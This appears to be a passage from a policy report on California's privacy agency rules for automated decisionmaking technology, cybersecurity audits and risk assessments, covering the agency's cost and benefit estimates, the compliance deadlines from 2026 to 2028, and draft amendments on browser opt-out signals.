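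For ADMT, the fall does come mainly from narrower scope. The original estimate averaged scenarios in which 25 to 100 percent of businesses were covered, whereas CPPA now put the share at 10 percent, or 5,233 businesses. At the economists' original cost per business, the first-year total would be roughly $114 million to $172 million. But the 10 percent figure is no better supported than the figures it replaced. The agency based it on its own "knowledge and expertise", and the true number will depend on how many employers and lenders conclude that their staff are involved enough in decisions to take their systems outside the definition of ADMT.

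Business groups still called the narrowed rules harmful. The estimates give them some support, since they put the total cost at $4.835 billion over ten years and initial costs for a small business at up to $36,950. But the ADMT rules account for only 9 percent of the ten-year total, so narrowing them further would have saved businesses comparatively little. Cybersecurity audits account for 71 percent, and CPPA noted that the statute itself requires the audits to be annual.

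CPPA raised its estimate of the benefits from $186 billion to $282 billion over ten years, almost entirely from less cybercrime, although the final audit rules require less and start later. The agency explained that reductions in cybercrime build up once the rules are fully in force. That is reasonable, but it would have been just as true of the original draft, so it does not explain why weaker rules should produce a larger benefit. The ADMT rules still have no separate benefit estimate.

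### From adoption to December 2026

The duties on ADMT begin on 1 January 2027. CPPA gives no extra time to systems already in use, so an employer that has for years used software to reject applicants must have its notice, its process for access requests, and its opt-out or exception ready by then. Since 1 January 2026, a business has had to complete a risk assessment before it starts any new processing that requires one. It has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way, and the first filings are due on 1 April 2028.

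The agency is meanwhile preparing amendments. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026), dated 8 October, mainly concerns browser settings that tell every website a person visits not to sell or share their data. It also touches sections 7221 and 7222, which contain the ADMT opt-out and access rights. The proposed text treats a browser signal as a request under a separate right, to stop the sale and sharing of data. That is the opt-out that still matters for advertising, which the ADMT rules now leave out. Someone who turned the setting on could stop the bookshop from passing their browsing to an advertising network, but would still see the shop's recommendations.

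The amendments were still drafts when they went to the board for its meeting of 5 and 6 November, according to CPPA's *November 5* (2026). The meeting materials also include early work on two further sets of rules, one on reducing friction and one on notices and disclosures. Drafts have no legal force, so businesses have to prepare for January under the text the board adopted in 2025.
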